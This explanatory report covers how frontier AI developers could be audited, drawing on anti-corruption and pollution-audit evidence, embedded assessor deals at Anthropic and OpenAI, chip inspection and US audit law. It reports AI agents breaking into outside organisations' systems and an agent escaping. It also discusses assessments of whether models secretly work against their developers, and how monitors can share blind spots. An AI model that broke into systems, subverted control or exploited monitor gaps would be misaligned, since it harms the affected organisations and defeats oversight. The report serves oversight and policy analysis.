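That result measures only the extra effect of having been audited. Both groups faced the same chance of a future audit, so comparing them leaves out whatever the lottery did to deter everyone. Avis and colleagues think mayors were unsure how likely a future audit was and revised their estimate after being audited. News of other people's audits had a similar effect. In places with local media, one more audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent.

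An audit also made later legal action 20 per cent more likely, and the researchers estimate from their model that fear of legal consequences accounts for 72 per cent of the fall in corruption. They found no reduction in mismanagement. That fits the theory fairly well, since a threat works better on people who choose to break a rule than on people who are bad at their jobs.

An experiment by Zamboni and Litschig (2015), summarised by Avis and colleagues, tested the effect of the threat of an audit. In May 2009, the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would randomly pick 30 of them for an audit a year later. This raised their chance of being audited by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent. This is the most useful of these results for a company deciding on an audit rate, because it shows that a moderate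 chance of an audit can change behaviour before any auditor arrives.

Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found less encouraging results when they studied the effect of Brazil's audits on bureaucrats instead of politicians. The only short-run improvement was in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities, where it lasted four years. They call this surprising, because the same audits help remove corrupt politicians from office, and corrupt bureaucrats can face severe legal penalties. One possible reason is that mayors answer to voters, who may read the audit report, while permanent officials, like engineers at an AI company, do not.

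In Puerto Rico, Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2015) found that audit reports published shortly before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement had faded by later rounds of audits. Avis and colleagues point out that Brazil assigned audits by lottery, so politicians could not anticipate them. The contrast is only weak evidence for unpredictable selection, because the two places differ in many other ways.

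### When the factory pays its own inspector

A company can draw its sample perfectly and still learn nothing if the auditors have a reason not to report what they find. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with its pollution audits. From 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the factory chose and paid. The problem arose even though a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

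Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under the old rules reported that 93 per cent of factories met the legal limit for particulates, such as dust and soot, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Here the auditors produced the bunching, placing 73 per cent of their readings just below the limit, where 19 per cent of the engineers' readings fell.

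Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors probably took no samples at all.

The researchers and the state regulator then tried a different system at about half of 473 factories for two years:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to pay for real measurements.
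3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

False reports that a factory met the limit fell by about 80 per cent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the scheme. But auditors under the new system still put 39 per cent of their particulate readings just below the limit, when the true share was about 14 per cent.

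Factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest but clearly measurable drop, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear even from an honest report.

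The four changes were introduced together, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the factories in the new system jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the bonus began at the same time for every factory in the new system, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. The changes also probably depend on each other, since repeat checks do little good if a lenient auditor can still win next year's contract.

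Olken found something similar when he gave ordinary people in some villages anonymous comment forms about the road project. When schools distributed the forms, missing spending fell by roughly five to nine percentage points, although not all of the estimates were statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads with ties to the village government distributed them, missing spending did not fall, and the comments were more favourable. Olken suspects that the heads gave the forms to people who already liked the project.

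An AI developer could copy much of this. The team under audit should not choose its auditor, pay for the audit out of its own budget or decide which colleagues the auditor interviews. A second auditor should repeat some of the audits without seeing the first verdict. Comparing the two verdicts would also give the company a rough estimate of how many breaches its auditors miss.

Such a system can be only partly independent, because the company still employs everyone in it. In Gujarat, auditors were paid from a fund the factories did not control. For audits of the company's leaders, the closest equivalent would be an outside body that chooses the auditors and sets their fees. Anthropic already has part of this arrangement, since its trustees approve the choice of outside reviewers for its Risk Reports.

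### What changes at an AI developer

Village roads and factory chimneys are much easier to audit than decisions about AI models. The evidence best supports the general point that people respond to the threat of a check when the checker is independent and the findings have consequences. It can't be used to predict that audits would reduce breaches at an AI company by 8 or 30 per cent.

Random sampling suits only decisions that are made often. A developer may make thousands of small technical changes a month but approve only 30 large training runs a year. Auditing 20 per cent of those runs would cover six, which is too few to estimate anything reliably and would probably miss a rare disaster. The company should have an independent reviewer check all 30.

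The people under audit are also unusually skilled. They may have written the monitoring software and know what it overlooks, so they might easily satisfy an auditor who works from a checklist. The company will probably need other researchers to do some of the auditing, and these auditors may be friends with the people they audit or hope to join their team. Olken suggests rotating auditors frequently, because villages might find it easier to bribe an auditor they already know. Researchers would be more likely to offer favours than cash, but rotation should help for the same reason.

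The company could have software check every change instead. If the software recognises only 30 per cent of breaches, each breach has a 30 per cent chance of discovery. The chance is 3.5 per cent with human auditors who recognise 70 per cent of breaches but check only one change in 20. However, software may miss the same kinds of breach every time, and an engineer who learns which kinds it misses can commit them with no chance of discovery. If human auditors also check a small random sample, those breaches again have some chance of being discovered.

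Many breaches are hard to define, so auditors will sometimes accuse people who did nothing wrong. Olken could measure the gravel in a road, but auditors must use judgment to decide whether a researcher was right to call an incident minor. In the earlier example, a monthly sample of 100 changes contains half a breach on average, and the auditors recognise 70 per cent of breaches, so they correctly find about 0.35 a month. If they also wrongly flag 2 per cent of the sound changes, they make about two false accusations a month, and roughly 85 per cent of their findings are mistaken. A second auditor should therefore examine each finding before anyone faces a penalty.

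It helps if auditors start with questions that have definite answers, such as whether the right person approved the change, whether the required test took place and whether the record matches the system. But some audits should also examine the substance of a decision, because Indonesia shows the risk of checking only paperwork. Teams may produce excellent paperwork and take their risks somewhere else. To test the auditors, the company can plant a few harmless breaches, known only to the head of audit, and count how many they find.

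Penalties may be weak because an engineer who skips a test to meet a deadline is often doing what a manager wanted, and the manager is unlikely to punish that severely. Becker's formula leaves this out. Strong AI researchers can also find new jobs quickly, so even dismissal may not deter them much. A penalty for the whole team could work better. For three months after a serious breach, for example, the team might lose its right to make changes without approval. This would take away the speed that made the breach attractive and give the manager a reason to care about breaches.

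Finally, the harm may happen before the audit. When OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July 2026, its agents were back on the internet the next day, so a sample drawn at the end of the month would have come too late to be useful. The company can shorten this delay without doing more audits. If staff make 2,000 changes a month, auditing three or four random changes every day takes about as much work as auditing 100 at the end of the month. Each change has the same chance of being audited, but auditors see the selected ones within a day or so, when more of the damage may still be repairable.

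## What is audited at AI developers, and what does the law require?

No frontier developer appears to have published a programme of random audits of its own decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders examine some of their work, and since autumn 2026 both have arranged for embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside the company with an agreed period and scope. These checks mostly cover models, tests and written reports. Outsiders can rarely ask who approved a decision and on what evidence, and few laws give anyone the right to ask.

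### Anthropic's checks on its own policy

Anthropic regularly reviews how it carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside review. The outside reviewers assess whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic reported four shortfalls in 2024. An outside review should easily catch one of them, a round of tests that finished three days late. It could miss another, tests that left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, because testers can follow every procedure and still run a weak test.

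Anthropic promises to investigate each possible violation that an employee reports, record its findings and update the board every quarter, including on reports that prove unfounded. If a violation is real and creates a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly. But this process covers only what somebody noticed and was willing to report.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic reconsiders some of its decisions to use new models internally. It must also describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed, even temporarily, from those in the previous report. Anthropic decides which cases are noteworthy, and its policy does not provide for an independent auditor to check a random sample of safeguard changes for important ones the report left out. Such a check could show the board that the report was incomplete.

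An outside review of a whole Risk Report is more thorough than the yearly review of procedure. The reviewers see an almost unredacted text and comment on the reasoning, any claims they disagree with, and whether Anthropic's redactions to the public version are justified. They must protect confidential details but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

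Anthropic has to arrange such a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Otherwise, it has to do so only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need. The company judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. The board or the trustees can decide for themselves that the public version leaves out too much.

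Anthropic's most ambitious plan, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training data that conflict with the published principles for its models. The plan seems to belong to the company's safety roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets and not hard commitments. If it works, every critical action will get some scrutiny, which sampling alone cannot achieve. But the AI that searches the logs may have the same blind spots as the AI it monitors, especially if both are versions of Claude, so people should still read a random sample of the logs.

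| Check at Anthropic | How often | How cases are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review of the policy | "Regularly" | By the company, with no published method |
| Outside review of procedure | About once a year | The main procedural commitments; no published method for choosing cases |
| Look back at internal deployments | With each Risk Report | By risk, as the company assesses it |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | On request, or when the policy requires it | By the trustees, or by the model's abilities and the amount of redaction |
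| Investigation of staff reports | When a report arrives | By complaint |
| AI search of development logs | Planned | All critical activities, with AI picking out suspicious ones |
| Accenture's embedded assessment | Unclear | Unclear |

### Accenture as an embedded assessor

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded assessor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic says the assessors will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. This access is broad enough to include approval decisions, but it is unclear whether Accenture will choose which ones to examine. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for assessors' access,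 reporting and funding.

Accenture also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which pays it directly for the assessment. The two firms have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports, but it does not appear to have said whether a similar rule applies to embedded assessors. Auditors of the factories in Gujarat reported honestly far more often once the factories no longer chose and paid them, which is a good reason to worry about assessors' financial ties to developers.

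Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would use their own money. It already has an unpaid arrangement with METR, which assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, but METR approved the final text. The assessment tested one ability of one model, so it was not an audit of the company's decisions. Tom's Guide reports that METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. That investigation could come closer to an audit, because METR's proposed method includes interviewing employees as well as reading transcripts.

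### OpenAI's four assessors

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether its monitors cover every use. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm claims about capabilities and safeguards.

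The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in went further, but the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An auditor with thousands of decisions to examine would also be tempted to rely on AI agents, but might do better to read 50 of the decisions carefully.

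On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | What it may publish | How cases are chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Two reports, subject to redactions | Within an agreed scope, from material OpenAI selects |
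| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Unclear | Findings, on terms that are unclear | OpenAI and METR agree on the run; METR sets priorities within it |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | A report on released models only, subject to redactions | From selected tests and models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Unclear | Findings as the work progresses | Unclear |

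Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI. They will investigate four claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

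OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI confirms the information in a formal statement or Apollo has independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored an alert, the public would not learn of this without a record of the alert or confirmation from OpenAI, though it might learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

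The non-profit research laboratory Transluce published its terms in more detail than the other assessors did. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will start in early December, after OpenAI has approved each of them. OpenAI pays for computing power and equipment but not for the work. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will disclose what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It controls the text of its report but cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

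That last restriction excludes the models behind OpenAI's worst incidents. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it. OpenAI's directors will therefore have at least one source of information about its safety tests that its executives have not edited.

METR has some freedom to choose its own cases. It can sample saved copies of the model, records of what the model did, and the monitors' records, and it can run its own experiments. If METR drew some of those records at random, it could estimate how often the monitors missed bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than METR proposed. A second, broader assessment of the monitors still depends on an agreement about its scope.

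Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's researchers will be the main audience for its findings and will use them to improve safety, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors could find a dangerous model without ever learning whether the right person had approved the run that produced it. The closest thing to an exception is a second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027 and lasting about eight weeks. OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how test results affect its decisions to release models.

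### Do the assessors have employee-like access?

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that the agreements make it easy for the company to hide things and fall short of Altman's pledge. The researchers had worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, and according to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately with outside collaborators. They have a grievance against the company, but they also know what its employees can see. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to, since Altman had already promised that access.

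Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also says that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may discourage employees from reporting problems to someone outside the company.

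Access to Slack may matter even more for auditing decisions than for testing a model. On 27 June 2026, on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the ExploitGym run, and their reasons may have appeared mainly in messages to each other. An assessor who saw only the model's transcripts would know what the agents did but would struggle to find out who had judged it unimportant.

OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying assessors can see some of the resources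 its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

That is considerably more access than outside testers used to get, but, as Transluce itself says, it is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for starting with short pilots, because an outsider with unrestricted access to model weights and private messages would be a security risk, but it could have made that argument in September instead of promising more.

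EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the dispute intensified in December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

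Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run contains an enormous amount of material, but it covers only one stage of one model's training, and that material cannot show whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI planned Apollo's work in two phases, so the scope may still grow. If it doesn't, Apollo can at least publish why it could not reach some conclusions.

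### Designing an internal audit department

An internal audit department is a permanent alternative to visits by outsiders. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that such a department could find weak safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett warned that it would slow some work down, that executives could gain control over it, and that its value would depend on whether the auditors could recognise bad practices.

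Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, turn this idea into four choices. The first concerns scope. Auditors can examine the model, the technical systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions:

| Level | What auditors check | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal dangerous abilities and safeguards block harmful output | Quickly, as models and attacks change | High |
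| System | Whether access controls, logs, monitors and incident response work in practice | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who may decide, what stops a release, who hears about problems and who can override whom | Slowest | Low |

Approval tiers belong to the governance level, where audits are cheapest and interfere least with releases. A company that says it cannot delay its models for an audit could still have someone check whether last quarter's decisions had the required approvals. But auditors who looked only at governance could confirm that the right executive had signed every safety case without discovering that the tests behind them were poor. Gomez and colleagues therefore see an advantage in combining all three levels, although this costs the most.

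A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or have an internal chief audit executive lead a mixed team of employees and outside specialists. Using its own auditors makes leaks less likely, but they may be less independent. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed team because the company can then give its members different levels of access. For example, an employee could examine model weights while an outside specialist checks the approval records. The chief audit executive should still report to the board, because otherwise management may give the outsiders only the assignments it wants them to have.

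Access has similar trade-offs. Auditors may need organisation charts and policies, internal reports, interviews and incident records, or code and logs. Seeing more technical material helps them test a company's claims but increases the damage if they leak it. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, access that expires, and limits on how quickly an auditor can retrieve information. Auditors could still choose cases freely under these precautions, as long as the company had to produce whichever records they requested.

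Internal auditors usually choose what to audit by risk. The chief audit executive proposes a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it. Auditors can still use random selection within such a plan. For example, if the plan covers changes in network settings this quarter, they could pick at random which changes to examine.

"Frontier AI Auditing" defines four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The framework has 47 co-authors and comes from AVERI, an organisation led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. The lowest assurance level is an audit over a limited period. The highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A six-week pilot using material largely selected by the company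 would not justify a claim to the highest level.

### Yearly audits and a release every 110 days

The last of the four choices is how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues note that major models come out roughly every 110 days, while many companies plan audits annually. At that pace, if auditors examined a model released on 1 January and returned the following January, the company would release new models on 21 April, 9 August and 27 November in between. By the end of the year, the directors would be relying on findings about a model three releases old. Training compute also grows four- to fivefold a year, so the newest model may be much more capable than the one the auditors tested.

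Gomez and colleagues recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. Their comparison of the three levels suggests that a yearly audit may be enough for the rules on who makes decisions, that monitors and access controls need checking several times a year, and that every significant new model needs its own check. Auditing everything every 110 days would not be a good solution because auditors would have to rush, as Anthropic's testers did under their old three-month deadline, and researchers would spend much of their time answering the auditors' questions.

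In continuous auditing, software examines records as staff create them. This works well for checking facts, such as whether a second person approved a change, but people would still have to judge whether the approver understood the change. The board should also be able to order an immediate audit after a serious incident, because the people who write a yearly audit plan can't predict events such as an AI agent escaping.

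### Inspecting chips

An audit can start from the chips instead of a list of decisions. Yonadav Shavit proposed this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), mainly so that outsiders such as governments could verify that developers were obeying rules on large training runs. It would work as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a short digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
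2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including its data, settings and saved copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show which recorded run produced each fingerprint.
4. The inspectors repeat short stretches of the training to check that the record is genuine.

The inspectors would also have to keep track of who owns the chips, since a developer could otherwise train its secret model in a data centre they did not know about. Within a known data centre, they would need to inspect only a few chips to find a large run. If an unreported run uses 2,000 of 100,000 chips, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one chip from that run. A small run would be much easier to miss, and the later training that makes a model dangerous may be small.

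The plan is still a proposal, and no government or developer appears to use it. Chips would need secure software to record fingerprints that the chips' owner could not alter. Inspectors would also need a place to repeat the training without exposing the developer's data or weights.

A company could check its own staff more simply now, because it already controls the machines. It could pick chips and times at random, look up which job was running and ask to see the job's approval. This would also catch jobs that nobody had submitted for approval. OpenAI's Control Room already requires research jobs to have an identification number, which would make such a check easier. OpenAI does not appear to have said that it uses the numbers this way.

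### Three different legal duties

A law can require a developer to have someone oversee risk on behalf of the board, to publish its safety rules, or to let an auditor check whether it follows them. Most existing duties are of the first two kinds.

| Duty | Where it comes from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Have someone oversee risk and report to the board | Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice, for developers that sign it | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
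| | White House accord, voluntary | Signed September 2026 |
| Publish safety rules | California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Undergo an audit | Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 |
| | White House accord, voluntary | Signed September 2026 |

The EU's Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 8, a signatory must decide who is responsible for checking how well it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks, and the results must go to its board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues explain that the code lets the developer decide who does the checking and how. An internal audit department would be enough, so a signatory does not need an outside firm to audit its decisions. The code also calls for outside evaluators to test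 models in many cases, but they would not normally examine who approved which decisions.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they use outsiders to assess those risks and how they make sure staff follow the rules.

SB 53 gives published approval rules some legal force, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework requires an executive's consent before a release, skipping that step may be illegal. But the law does not require regular audits, so a skipped approval that harmed nobody could easily go undetected. The state has to rely mainly on what developers disclose, on incidents they must report, and on employees, whom the law protects if they report serious dangers.

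California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety rules and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives officials in a second state a reason to read the developers' frameworks closely, but it does not appear to require a yearly outside audit of the decisions made under them.

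Illinois's SB 315 contains the clearest audit duty, which requires audits from 2028. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release three or four between December 2026 and the start of 2028. The usefulness of the audits will depend heavily on who chooses the cases. An auditor who can request any approval record has a fair chance of finding that one is missing, but if the company picks the examples, they will probably all be in order.

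### The White House accord and bills about auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On paper, it combines board oversight with an outside audit, which neither California's law nor New York's appears to do.

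But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. If six weeks of looking at selected alignment tests counts towards an external audit, a company can largely keep its promise without letting anyone examine its approval decisions. The accord could still be useful if the companies' new board committees asked for more, since directors can commission audits that the law doesn't require.

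Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report auditor misconduct. Neither bill appears to be in force, and neither would by itself require a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

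SB 813 would give developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but they might look for the most lenient certifier, much as factories in Gujarat could choose a lenient auditor. The state would need to do occasional checks of its own to find certifiers that passed unsafe companies, and then withdraw those certifiers' approval. AB 1405 could make it easier to exclude auditors with a record of misconduct. The bill would matter more once an audit duty like Illinois's took effect, because many new firms would then have a reason to start auditing.

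## What has been measured about speed and control?

On 18 November 2026, a day after releasing two new models, OpenAI wrote that its new safety requirements (safety cases and stricter demands for evidence) "slow the pace of model releases" but give it more confidence. It does not appear to have published how much they slow releases.

California makes nearly the opposite complaint in its lawsuit. ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, who alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Both claims could be true, since a company can slow down and still move too fast. Outsiders would need to know how long approvals take and what goes wrong after them to judge either claim.

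### OpenAI's release dates

The easiest thing to measure from outside is the time between releases. These are the main models on OpenAI's release list since July, plus the pair it launched in November:

| Release | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 7 |
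| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | 27 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | 22 |

GPT-5.6 came out in the same week as the Hugging Face break-in, so none of these intervals ended before the break-in. The first interval was 56 days and the next four averaged 19 days, which, taken at face value, suggests that OpenAI sped up after it tightened its rules in August. Stricter approval is very unlikely to have caused the shorter intervals.

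One problem is that the models differ. Sol, Luna and Terra are cheaper or faster than Astra, which OpenAI presents as its most capable model. The two Astra releases were 75 days apart. That gap would have been shorter if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. For instance, a release on 15 October would have split it into gaps of 42 and 33 days. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model, which had become more persistent at completing tasks, "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI announced the delay on 28 September and launched the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol the next day, so a count of releases alone would not have shown the delay.

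The result also depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* lists a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. Including it would split the last interval into two, of 10 and 12 days. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but didn't begin rolling GPT-6 out to everyone in ChatGPT until 7 October.

A pause in training affects releases only after a lag, if at all. OpenAI launched two sets of models during its 11-day pause in September, presumably because it had already trained them. Any delay from that pause would appear weeks or months later, mixed with the effects of everything else the company did in the meantime.

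OpenAI says that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's approach. A company can respond to a rival's launch by hurrying its own model or by holding it back for improvements, and the release date alone does not show which it did.

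Even without these problems, there are too few releases to detect reliably whether a new rule slows them. The five intervals average 26 days, with a standard deviation of 18. If they are typical, a company would need about 50 intervals before the rule and 50 after it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-day increase in the average interval. At one release every 26 days, each set of 50 would take about three and a half years.

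Direct figures on approvals would be much more useful, but few are known. The Safety and Security Committee formally requested a delay twice, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many releases it reviewed. Two requests in five releases would suggest a demanding committee, while two in 50 would suggest a fairly permissive one.

OpenAI has also described delays that a faster reviewer would not shorten, because the time goes into repairing safeguards. In August, it blocked training runs that fell short of its new requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, as saying that researchers would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes to get there".

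### What happened when AI doubled the number of code changes

One software company has much better records of what happens when people produce changes faster than their colleagues can check them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized firm whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of code changes they merged each month.

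A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. The researchers studied 196,212 pull requests submitted by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

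The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of the increase. The researchers' main estimate was that it raised a developer's output by 46 per cent, and some of their other methods gave considerably lower estimates. But reviewers still had to deal with the whole increase.

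The firm's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, because it also had more developers. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median size of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

| | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
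| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages make the change look smaller than it was, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People did far more reviewing, and the number they reviewed rose from about 89 to 211, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add. Still, people probably didn't read twice as many changes, most of them longer, with the same care.

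He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, became a slightly smaller share of the total. Bug fixes grew faster than other work, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new AI-written code. AI-written pull requests also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size.

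The company stopped having people review about a fifth of its changes, and nothing obviously broke. Much of the old review may therefore have been unnecessary, which is a reason to delegate more. But reverts count only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. The firm was also an unusually favourable case because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, the type of work where the gains were largest.

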